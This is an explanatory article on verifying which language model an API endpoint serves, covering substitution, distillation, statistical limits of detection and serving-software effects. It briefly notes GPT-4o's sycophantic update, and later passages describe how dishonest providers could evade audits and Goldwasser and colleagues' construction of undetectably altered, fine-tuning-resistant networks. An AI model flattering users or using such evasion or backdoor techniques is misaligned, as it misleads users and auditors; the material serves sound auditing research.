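# Identifying AI Models from Their Outputs: Statistical Limits, Distillation and Substitution

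## What it means to identify a model from its outputs

Model identification means trying to work out which language model wrote a set of answers, with the answers as the main evidence. The problem exists because most people use large language models through a hosted service. A program sends a request that names a model and receives text, but the caller never sees the model or the machines that run it. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model names in such services as claims that a client still has to verify. Running the model oneself would remove the doubt, but this is expensive even when the developer has published the model for download. The paper cites the official guide for Kimi K2, an open model, in which the smallest deployment for long inputs uses 16 data-centre processors.

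Buyers pay by model name, so they need to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. Benchmark authors need to know which model they are scoring. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that the HELM benchmark evaluates models through third-party services, so readers could attribute a degraded copy's score to the original. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a safety auditor who examines a model before release and later needs to know whether the public received the same one. Its example from regulation is xAI's Grok. Reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors led to official action in Europe and the United States, yet it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. Developers who suspect a rival of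 copying already know their own model well and want to recognise it inside someone else's product.

### A model as a probability distribution

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The textbook's toy example gives four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". In practice, language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network computes the probabilities. Its parameters, loosely called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

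To write a whole answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For purposes of identification, a model is a conditional distribution that gives the probability of every possible answer to each prompt. Any one answer is a single draw from the distribution for its prompt. Different models can return the same answer, and a model can vary its answer to the same prompt, so the evidence has to be statistical.

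Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities is called sampling. (Always taking the likeliest token is greedy decoding.) Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The network first gives each candidate i a raw score uᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "all" has probability 0.44 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.1, while at T = 10 the four candidates are nearly level.

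Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced the incoherence of text sampled without truncation to a long tail of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. The paper proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both methods, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the toy example, setting p = 0.9 removes "that" and raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.48.

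These habits can distinguish models only if they differ from one model to another. Models agree on a lot, but each also departs from the others in its own consistent ways. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". A model that answers "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender" tends to answer "petrichor" again.

### Why an endpoint is more than its weights

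An endpoint is the service that answers requests under a model's name. The weights are one part of it. The provider also chooses a temperature, a truncation rule and a numerical precision. It usually doesn't document the first two. It may also add a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before the user's input. Quantisation lowers the precision by storing the weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly shifts the probabilities.

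The serving software also affects a model's outputs. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five serving programs and a reference implementation, keeping weights, decoding settings and hardware constant. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark on the reference implementation but 61.9% on a program called Ollama. A caller who saw only the lower score might well have suspected a different model. In 17 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, the best and worst programs were less than six points apart.

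Wu and colleagues therefore study what they call a served model instance. They write the advertised claim as C = (m, ν, q, φ, ℰ), where m is the model family, ν its version, q the numerical precision, φ the decoding and serving settings, and ℰ the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. Text from an endpoint can show that it does not behave as C implies, but not which of the five parts changed or whether the change was deliberate.

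The claimed model is the model the provider says is answering. To check the claim, an auditor usually wants a reference, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model, either run locally from published weights or accessed through the developer. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the developer's own service is normally the only reference available. An outsider can use it to check a reseller, but can check the developer only by comparing the service's current outputs with its earlier ones.

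### Four questions under one name

"Which model is this?" can mean at least four things, and the methods for one do not carry over neatly to another.

Verification means checking whether the endpoint serves the claimed model. For example, a customer who pays for Llama 3.1 405B wants to know whether the much smaller 70B version is answering. Gao and colleagues treat this as a two-sample problem. In this procedure, called an equality test, the auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

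In identification, a tester works out which known model an endpoint's answers most resemble, without relying on any claim about which model it serves. Parikh scores the answers against a recorded profile, or fingerprint, of each of the 94 models and names the model most likely to have produced them. This is closed-set identification, which assumes that the true model is on the list and returns a name even if it is not. Parikh could not score four endpoints advertised as Qwen3.5 122B because that model was not on the list. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these", so it needs a rule for how poor the best match can be before the tester rejects it.

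Lineage concerns whether someone made one model from another, by fine-tuning the original on further data, merging its weights with a third model's, or distilling it. The company Writer, for example, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. On Parikh's questions, Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match, but Parikh adds that this does not prove that either derives from the other. Models can also resemble each other for other reasons; *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from single-token answers, cites research in which shared training data gave separate models shared dispositions.

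The remaining question is whether the model behind a name has changed. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to a training update and withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that this was not a substitution from the provider's standpoint. But researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. Gao and colleagues also use their equality test to check for such changes, comparing an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones instead of with the reference.

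The same endpoint can pass one kind of identification test and fail another. If a provider compresses the claimed model's weights, an equality test may reject the endpoint even though its answers still resemble that model's more than those of any other model on a list. A fine-tuned model should fail verification against its parent, but this failure is not evidence against its descent from that parent. A provider that has served the same wrong model since launch will pass every check for change.

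### Substitution, distillation and two ways of passing off

Substitution means answering requests with a model other than the claimed one. The usual motive is cost, and the usual substitute is an older release, a smaller sibling or a cheap model from another family. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also mention a milder case, in which a provider under heavy load reroutes requests to a less busy variant. A provider need not substitute every time. In partial substitution it uses the other model for a fraction ρ of requests, so that the caller draws from a mixture:

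P_mixed(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · P_claimed(y | x) + ρ · P_substitute(y | x).

At ρ = 0.1, about 20 answers in 200 come from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting such mixtures, notes that no single response reveals the substitution.

Writers disagree about whether a quantised copy is a substitute. Cai and colleagues count it as one. Wu and colleagues put undisclosed quantisation in a separate class, and *API-TAIL* treats some changes of precision as legitimate but sets aside endpoints with very coarse four-bit weights. It seems cleaner to treat precision as a property of the endpoint, so that a quantised copy is the claimed model served differently. Whether the customer has a complaint then depends on what the provider promised. Published detection rates depend on whether quantised copies count as substitutes, so a reader comparing rates has to check how each paper classified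 them.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do it openly. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the model with the 16-point spread above, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own, much larger R1. Its starting weights came from one laboratory and its later training data from another, so a correct answer to "what does it derive from?" may include more than one name.

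These practices allow two kinds of misrepresentation. A provider can sell a cheaper model under a better one's name. The auditor then knows which model to compare the endpoint with, and the provider benefits from making its answers resemble that model's. Alternatively, a company can sell another laboratory's model, or a model distilled from it, as its own work. The auditor must then find a likely source first, because the product's new name doesn't identify one, and the seller benefits from making the answers differ from the source's. There may also be an innocent explanation, since some licences let a company build on a published model and sell the result. Evidence that one model descends from another doesn't show whether the company had permission or what it told its customers.

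### What the auditor can see

All endpoints return text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose and perhaps to a few runners-up. An auditor working from text alone needs about a thousand draws to estimate, to within three percentage points, that "all" has probability 0.44, but can get the figure from a single reply that includes log-probabilities. In a survey dated March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 candidates at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. They also warn that a dishonest provider could recognise an audit query and attach log-probabilities from the genuine model.

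Weights give an auditor the fullest access to a model, because the auditor can run it and compute the probability of any text under it. In *API-TAIL*, the auditor sees only text from the endpoint but uses the published weights of the claimed model to score how improbable each returned answer is. Ventor-QTest similarly requires log-probabilities from the reference model but only ordinary text from the endpoint under test. So "text only" usually describes access to the endpoint, and the auditor may have far more access to the reference model.

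### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. In an equality test, the null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference draw their answers from the same distribution. The auditor fixes the rule for rejecting it in advance. The rule's false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is how often it flags an endpoint whose distribution matches the reference's, and its power is how often it flags one whose distribution differs.

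Suppose the reference model completes "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44% of the time. The auditor sends the phrase to the endpoint 100 times and flags the endpoint if "all" comes back 53 times or more. If the endpoint serves the reference model, this rule wrongly flags it about 4% of the time. If the endpoint instead serves a substitute that answers "all" 59% of the time, the rule flags it about 90% of the time, so the test's power is about 90%. If the provider uses the substitute for only a tenth of requests, the overall rate of "all" is 45.5% and the power drops to about 8%.

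A figure for power therefore means little without the substitute, the fraction ρ, the number of requests and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a rule that flags everyone has perfect power. How well any rule can perform depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The absence of a flag does not prove an endpoint's identity, since at 8% power a dishonest provider escapes detection 92 times in 100.

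The claimed model itself produces a rate of 59% at temperature 0.5, so the rule would flag an honest provider who prefers that setting nine times in ten. *API-TAIL* deals with this through a composite null, a null hypothesis that covers every legitimate way of serving the claimed model instead of one reference setting, including various temperatures, truncation rules, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. But to keep false alarms below 5% at temperature 0.5 as well, the auditor must raise the threshold from 53 to 68, and the substitute, with its rate of 59%, then passes almost every time. To detect it, the auditor needs answers that no legitimate setting would produce. Changing the temperature never reverses which of two candidates is more likely, so an endpoint that returned "the" more often than "all" over many draws would still stand out, unless a hidden system prompt had changed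 their probabilities.

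## Theory: what total variation distance allows and forbids

An auditor who counts how often an endpoint answers "all" is using one rule out of a great many. Total variation distance (TV) limits every possible rule at once. Take a single prompt, and let P be the claimed model's distribution over answers and Q the distribution that the endpoint actually draws from. Then

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|,

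where A can be any set of answers. The two forms agree because the largest gap comes from taking A to be every answer that Q gives more often than P.

In the toy example with four candidate words, top-p truncation at 0.9 removes only "that" and moves its 8% probability to the other words, so the TV between the truncated and untruncated settings is 0.08. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 shifts more probability towards "all", and the TV is about 0.15.

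### The limit for one response

Any rule for judging a single response comes down to a set A of answers that trigger a flag. Its false-alarm rate is P(A). Its miss rate, the chance of passing a dishonest endpoint, is 1 − Q(A). The two add up to 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)], and the bracket can't exceed TV, so

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

Statisticians call this Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves it and shows that the likelihood-ratio rule always reaches equality. This rule flags an answer when Q gives it at least as much probability as P does. If honest and dishonest endpoints are equally common, the best rule errs with probability (1 − TV)/2.

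At TV = 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%, against 50% for a coin toss. An auditor who tolerates 5% false alarms has at most 15% power. Both limits apply even to an auditor who knows P and Q exactly, and one who has to learn them from samples will do worse.

Papers on detection often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots power against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Guessing gives ½ and a perfect detector gives 1. By Le Cam's lemma, power is at most the false-alarm rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. The curve therefore lies under a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line is

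½ + TV − TV²/2,

which is 0.595 at TV = 0.1. Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, introduced this ceiling for a related question, whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

The likelihood-ratio detector does not always reach the AUROC ceiling, although Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as if it does. Its ROC curve touches the 45-degree line at one or more thresholds but can lie below the line everywhere else. Suppose one model answers "yes" 50% of the time and another 60%, and both otherwise answer "no". TV is 0.1, but the best AUROC is only 0.55. In general, the best AUROC lies between ½ + TV/2 and the ceiling. Correcting this error changes the constants in their later results but not the orders of magnitude.

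### Is detection impossible or always possible?

If language models come to write exactly as people do, the TV between human and machine text goes to zero, and the AUROC of even the best detector goes to ½. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls this an impossibility result. The abstract of the journal version of Sadasivan et al. more modestly describes a "theoretical framework" that connects AUROC to TV.

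Chakraborty and colleagues objected that a detector rarely has to judge from one text. Someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. With N independent texts, the relevant distance is between the distributions of whole collections. This distance never shrinks as N grows, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast.

Their proof rests on counting. Let A be the set of texts on which the two sources differ most, so that one source lands in A with probability p and the other with probability p + TV. Collect N texts, count how many fall in A, and put the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. A standard bound on sums of independent events (the Chernoff bound) then keeps each kind of error below

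exp(−N · TV²/2).

For TV = 0.1, N = 600 samples bring both error rates under 5% for any two distributions, provided the tester knows which set A to count. The proof shows only that on the order of 1/TV² samples are enough for detection. The theorem's claim that detection "requires" this many is too strong, because some pairs of sources need far fewer.

Both results are right, because they apply the same lemma to different observations. The bound of Sadasivan et al. applies to someone who has one text and can't get another, such as a reader looking at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. An auditor of an endpoint can send the prompt again, which is the case Chakraborty et al. describe. Their possibility result still requires a fixed gap between the output distributions of the claimed model and its substitute. If each new substitute is closer to the claimed model than the last, the auditor needs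 more samples each time.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the claim on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs paired with machine-written continuations. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% on single texts to 97% on pairs from the same source. If the classifier's scores followed normal distributions, a second equally informative text would raise AUROC only to about 81%, so part of the gain probably came from retraining the classifier on pairs. Paraphrasing the machine text reduced detection by roughly 15%, though detection still improved with length.

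Length helps for much the same reason as repetition. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) studies a single text and a model whose probabilities the tester can compute. The test averages the surprise of the text's tokens, where a token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It compares this average with the model's entropy, which is the average surprise expected if the model chose the tokens. If the model wrote the text, the two figures converge as the text gets longer. If another source wrote it, the average surprise converges to the cross-entropy, which is the average surprise expected under the model's probabilities when that source chooses the tokens. In each case, the chance that the average differs from the value it converges to by more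 than any fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of tokens.

Their bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give the number of tokens needed. Comparing averages works only if the cross-entropy differs from the model's own entropy. A substitute that is more predictable on some tokens and less predictable on others could match the average while producing quite different text. The tester also needs the prompt, which an auditor who wrote it will have. Without it, a story about a capybara astrophysicist looks very surprising, even if a user asked for one.

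All these exponential rates assume independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to samples that depend on one another, as sentences on one topic do, and show that more samples are needed as the dependence gets stronger. This is a reason to start a new session for every request when testing an endpoint.

### How many responses an auditor needs

The figure of 600 covers the worst case at TV = 0.1. To find out how many responses a particular pair of models needs, it helps to have a quantity that behaves simply when draws are repeated. TV doesn't, but the Hellinger distance does. Define the overlap B and the squared Hellinger distance H² by

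B = Σ_y √(P(y) · Q(y)), H² = 1 − B.

Identical distributions have B = 1, and distributions with no answer in common have B = 0. For N independent responses the sum factorises and the overlap is simply Bᴺ. Two standard inequalities connect the overlap to TV:

1 − B ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − B²).

The same inequalities apply to collections of N responses, with Bᴺ in place of B. For both errors to be at most 5%, the TV between the two collections must be at least 0.9, which by the right-hand inequality requires Bᴺ to be at most about 0.44. By the left-hand inequality, Bᴺ = 0.05 is low enough to guarantee those error rates. Since Bᴺ is close to exp(−N · H²) when H² is small, the required N then lies between about 0.83/H² and 3/H².

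For one response, the same inequalities give TV²/2 ≤ H² ≤ TV, so the number of responses needed is between order 1/TV and order 1/TV². At TV = 0.1, the range is about 8 to 600. Two examples show what determines where a pair of models falls in this range.

Suppose the claimed model gives a certain answer 50% of the time and the substitute gives it 60% of the time. The overlap is √(0.5 × 0.6) + √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.9949, so H² is 0.0051, close to the smallest value that TV = 0.1 permits. An auditor can only count answers and wait for the two expected counts to separate. A normal distribution leaves 5% beyond 1.645 standard deviations, so the usual formula gives

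N = (1.645 × [√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.6 × 0.4)] / 0.1)² ≈ 265.

Because counts are whole numbers, the exact requirement is slightly higher. Both errors first fall below 5% at 268 responses, with the test flagging counts of 148 or more.

Now suppose 10% of the substitute's answers are ones the claimed model never gives, and the substitute otherwise behaves like the claimed model. TV is again 0.1, but H² is 1 − √0.9 = 0.051, ten times as large as before. A single such answer proves the substitution, and an honest endpoint never produces one. The auditor misses the substitute only if no such answer appears in N responses, which has probability 0.9ᴺ. This is 5.2% at N = 28 and 4.7% at N = 29, so 29 responses are enough to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

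At the same total variation distance, an auditor needs about nine times as many requests to detect a substitute that shifts the frequencies of ordinary answers as to detect one that occasionally produces something the claimed model can't.

### What partial substitution does to these numbers

Subtracting P from the mixture (1 − ρ)P + ρQ leaves ρ(Q − P), so for every prompt

TV(P, mixture) = ρ · TV(P, Q).

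At ρ = 0.1, the 60% answer rate becomes 51%, and a TV of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The sample-size formula then gives about 27,000 responses. For the substitute with forbidden answers, those answers make up 1% of all responses. The chance of seeing none of them in N responses is 0.99ᴺ, so the auditor needs 299 responses to bring that chance below 5%.

| How the substitute differs (TV = 0.1) | Responses if it handles every request | Responses if it handles a tenth |
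|---|---|---|
| Gives one answer 60% of the time instead of 50% | about 265 | about 27,000 |
| Gives forbidden answers 10% of the time | 29 | 299 |

When only the frequencies of answers shift, N grows as 1/ρ², so a provider that cheats a tenth as often makes N a hundred times as large. With forbidden answers, N grows only as 1/ρ.

Much of that advantage depends on the claimed model never giving the telltale answers. Suppose it gives them 1% of the time, and partial substitution raises the rate to 2%. A single telltale answer no longer proves substitution, and the auditor needs roughly 1,600 responses instead of 299. The formulas also assume that the provider decides at random which model handles each request. If it switches models only in busy hours, an auditor who sends a thousand requests on a quiet morning will miss the switch.

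### The choice of prompts

The total variation distance (TV) between two models depends on the prompt. If both always answer "4" when asked for two plus two, their TV on that prompt is zero, even if they write very different essays. On "Name a smell", the same models might have a TV near 1.

If the auditor picks prompts at random from a list, the TV for a prompt together with its answer is the average of the TVs on the individual prompts. Suppose the TV is 0 on nine of ten prompts and 0.1 on the tenth. The average is then 0.01. An auditor who spreads requests evenly over the list wastes nine in ten of them, while one who knew which prompt mattered would send only that prompt. An auditor who does spread requests should still tally the answers to each prompt separately, because pooling them would dilute the signal further. Finding the informative prompts usually requires some idea of the likely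 substitutes.

Processing the answers can't add information about which model wrote them, and it can lose some. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, for instance, two models with equal accuracy become indistinguishable, even if their wording never matches. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that a small TV therefore limits how much two models' scores can differ. If the TV on a benchmark's prompts is at most 0.01, the models' average scores differ by at most 0.01, for any score between 0 and 1 computed from a single answer.

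### Long answers and blind sampling

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows both distributions, or at least which answers to count. This is reasonable when the auditor suspects a particular substitute. If the substitute is unknown, the auditor has to look for any kind of difference, which is very hard when answers are long.

If an answer has n tokens and each token has two possible values, there are 2ⁿ possible answers. Suppose the claimed model picks among all of them with equal probability, and the substitute picks with equal probability among a secret half of them. The TV is ½, much larger than in the earlier examples. An auditor who knew the secret half could tell the models apart fairly reliably from five responses, because the substitute's responses would always all fall in that half, while the claimed model's would do so only one time in 32.

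An auditor who doesn't know which half the answers come from learns nothing until an answer repeats. As in the birthday problem, a repeat becomes likely only after about 2^(n/2) responses. Price and colleagues cite this as the general lower bound for tests that use independent whole answers. For n = 100, it is about 10¹⁵ responses.

Language models aren't built to hide their differences this way, and practical equality tests need far fewer responses because they compare selected features of the text. But because of the worst case, no such test can be guaranteed to detect every possible substitute.

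### Querying one token at a time

The exponential barrier disappears if the auditor can supply any opening of an answer, called a prefix, and ask for the next token. Price and colleagues study this setting. Their goal is to estimate the TV between two models' n-token answers to within ε, with a success probability of at least 0.9. This is more demanding than deciding whether the models are the same or different.

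The number of queries needed depends on what each query returns. In the table, K is the largest number of candidates that either model allows for the next token, and σ is the relative error in noisy probabilities. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| What a query returns | Queries that suffice | Queries that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² |
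| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² |

For answers of 500 tokens, 20 candidates per token and a margin of 0.05, the bound in the first row is about two billion queries and the bound in the second is about 200,000. The earlier bound for sampled tokens was n³m/ε⁵, where m is the vocabulary size. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 tokens, but its developers recommend sampling from only the top 20, so replacing m with K would by itself reduce that bound by a factor of about 7,600.

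With exact probabilities, the upper and lower bounds match, so no method can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. In the proof, each difference between the two models appears only after a long secret prefix. The auditor needs about n queries to find one, and each one found gives as much information as one toss of a coin whose bias is the TV. Estimating that bias to within ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, and therefore about n/ε² queries. With sampled tokens, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of n, and Price and colleagues leave that gap open.

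These results require an endpoint that lets the caller write the beginning of the answer. If the endpoint accepts only a prompt and returns only a finished answer, without log-probabilities, the auditor is limited to blind sampling.

### The likelihood-ratio estimator

With exact probabilities the method is short. Call the two distributions π and μ.

1. Fix the margin ε and the permitted chance of failure δ, and set N to ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), rounded up. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 this is 600.
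2. Draw N complete answers from π.
3. For each answer x, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under π, and do the same under μ. This gives log π(x) and log μ(x).
4. Compute R = 1 − μ(x)/π(x), and replace it by 0 if it is negative.
5. Average the N values of R.

The average converges to TV because weighting each R by π(x) and summing gives the total amount by which π exceeds μ, which equals TV. Every R lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme values can't distort the average much, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the N in the first step.

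To check this on the toy example, let π be the untruncated distribution and μ the one without "that". R is 0 for the three surviving words, because μ is larger than π for each of them, and 1 for "that", because μ is zero there. Since "that" comes up 8% of the time under π, the average of R is 0.08, as it should be.

When the probabilities are noisy, their errors multiply along the answer. Even an engine compared with itself appears to be at a positive distance, because two noisy readings of the same probability rarely agree. Repeating each query and averaging the readings reduces the error. Keeping the accumulated error small takes about nσ² repeats at each of the n positions, which gives the n²σ² in the table. Price and colleagues reduce the number of queries further with multilevel Monte Carlo, which makes rough estimates for many answers and careful estimates for a few, then uses the careful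 ones to correct the rough ones.

This scheme treats a sampled token as a very noisy reading that puts all the probability on one candidate, with σ² just below K. Real engines are much less noisy. The noisiest reading in the main experiment of Price and colleagues had σ = 0.019. At n = 500 tokens, n²σ² is then about 90, which is small compared with n, so noisy probabilities are nearly as useful as exact ones.

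Working from sampled tokens alone is hard in practice too. On a synthetic problem, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities to reach the same accuracy. On a real engine, a typical 500-token answer contained at least one token with a probability below one in a thousand, and estimating such a probability by resampling takes more than a thousand samples at that position.

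### Why TV instead of KL divergence

Engineers who compare two versions of a model more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)),

a relative of the loss that developers minimise when they train a model, including a student on a teacher's answers. Its great convenience is that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. TV has no such rule, which is why estimating it took new work.

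Price and colleagues object that KL is infinite whenever P gives any probability to an answer that Q never gives. In the toy example, truncation moves 8% of the probability, yet the KL divergence from the original to the truncated distribution is infinite. The same happens if two providers sample from the top 20 and the top 30 tokens, or if one of them filters out swear words. In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate KL, because an unseen answer could make it infinite.

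TV measures only how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If two endpoints have a TV of 0.01, their draws can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time. A small KL guarantees a small TV, through Pinsker's inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2), but KL can be arbitrarily large even when TV is small. When two models are nearly always distinguishable, TV is close to 1 and can't show which of two poor matches is worse, whereas KL still can.

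### Same weights, different distributions

Price and colleagues used their estimators to compare two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Both ran the small open model Qwen3-0.6B with the same weights and numerical precision, at temperature 1, sampling from the top 20 tokens. Each program generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint."

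The total variation distance was 0.586. The formula for one response implies that an ideal judge who knew both programs' probabilities could correctly identify which one wrote a given story about 79% of the time.

On this prompt, the two programs' log-probabilities for a token differed with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. If these differences are roughly independent, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.05 × √500, or 1.1, which is enough to make a whole story three times as probable under one program as under the other. About half of the measured distance came from the 29% of stories that the other program could not have written, because some token fell just outside that program's top 20.

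This makes the distance sensitive to settings. It rose to 0.86 with sampling from the top 5 tokens and fell to 0.45 with the top 100. It also depended on the prompt, from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. Code contains more tokens that the model is nearly sure of, and the programs disagree less about those. The estimate also dropped to 0.363 when Price and colleagues kept the stories fixed and recomputed only the probabilities, handling 256 requests at a time instead of 512.

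Both programs have an interface for scoring finished text, but it uses a different code path from text generation, so its probabilities can differ from the ones used to generate the text. SGLang's scoring interface gave zero probability to 37% of the stories that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues instead replayed each story through the normal generation process, forcing each token in turn and recording the probability the program had computed for it.

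Pape and colleagues had already found that serving software can move benchmark scores, usually by a few points. The TV figures show that outputs can change much more than such scores reveal. The possibility result of Chakraborty and colleagues implies that any fixed gap becomes detectable with enough responses, including the gap between vLLM and SGLang. An auditor who tests for exact equality will therefore eventually flag an honest provider that differs only in its choice of software.

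Changing the serving program could shift a model's answers by more than a small amount of substitution does. Across the story and coding prompts, Price and colleagues found that the programs disagreed about the log-probability of a token with probability p by about 0.09 × (1 − p), which they offer as a suggestive pattern from two prompts. If the pattern held for a one-word answer that the claimed model gives 50% of the time, changing the serving program would typically move that rate by about two percentage points. In the earlier example, a provider that substituted on a tenth of requests moved the rate by one percentage point.

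## Theory: models that no test of outputs can tell apart

No test of outputs can distinguish an endpoint from the claimed model if the two have exactly the same output distribution. If they differ by a fixed amount, an auditor who keeps sending requests will eventually detect the difference, unless finding it would take more computation than anyone has or the provider can remove it on the auditor's prompts alone.

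### Different weights, same function

A small neural network is enough to show that behaviour doesn't determine weights. Suppose it has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = v₁ · g(w₁·x) + v₂ · g(w₂·x) + … + vₘ · g(wₘ·x).

Each term is one hidden unit, where wⱼ holds the weights on the unit's inputs, g is a fixed function and vⱼ is the weight on its output. Swapping the first two units, together with their weights, changes the order of the terms but not their sum. The swap changes the weight file and its checksum, but f still gives the same output for every input. Ten distinct units allow 3,628,800 orderings, and language models contain layers with thousands of units. On a real processor, adding the terms in a new order can change the last digits of the sum, but such rounding differences also arise when different programs serve an unaltered model.

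A test of outputs can therefore verify a model's output distribution but never its weights. Fine-tuning can reveal differences between models whose outputs are identical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert any neural network N into a network N′ of similar size that computes the same function, so no query can distinguish the two, but that can't be fine-tuned by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. N′ has built-in error correction, so changing any single weight leaves its output unchanged, and gradient descent finds no direction to move in.

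If an endpoint has the claimed model's distribution on every prompt, its answers are just as good, so a buyer who only wants answers has no reason to care which weights produce them. The weights matter if the buyer plans to fine-tune the model, because N′ would be useless for that.

A safety evaluator can apply a refusal rate measured on one system to any other system with the same output distribution, but can't do the same with a finding about how easily fine-tuning removes those refusals, since N and N′ would give opposite results.

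An owner who claims a model was stolen wants to show where its weights came from. Shuffling the hidden units doesn't help a thief evade an output test, because the outputs stay the same. However, matching outputs don't strictly prove copying, since other weights could compute the same function. An exact match across many varied prompts would be hard to explain without copying, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about how people build models rather than on a mathematical proof.

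### Differences that no efficient test finds

Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if the TV between them, which takes every set of answers into account, is zero or close to it. Cryptographers also use a weaker notion, computational indistinguishability, which considers only the sets that a test can recognise in a reasonable time. Two distributions can therefore be computationally indistinguishable even when the TV between them is large.

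Formally, let n be a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key, and let Pₙ and Qₙ be two distributions for each n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every randomised algorithm D that runs in time polynomial in n, the gap

|Pr[D outputs 1 on a draw from Pₙ] − Pr[D outputs 1 on a draw from Qₙ]|

eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

A pseudorandom generator is the standard example. It might stretch a 128-bit key into 1,000 bits that look random. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so its total variation distance (TV) from true randomness is almost exactly 1. Someone who tried every key could recognise its output from a single string, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. More samples wouldn't help, because the limit is computing time.

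Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) used this idea to build an undetectable watermark, a hidden pattern that only the holder of a secret key can find in a model's text. Models ordinarily use random numbers to choose tokens. In their scheme, the model starts an answer this way, and once the text contains enough randomness, the software computes the remaining numbers from that text and the key. The key holder can recompute the numbers and check whether the tokens follow them. Their theorem assumes one-way functions exist. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), this was the first undetectable watermark with any provable robustness to changes in the text.

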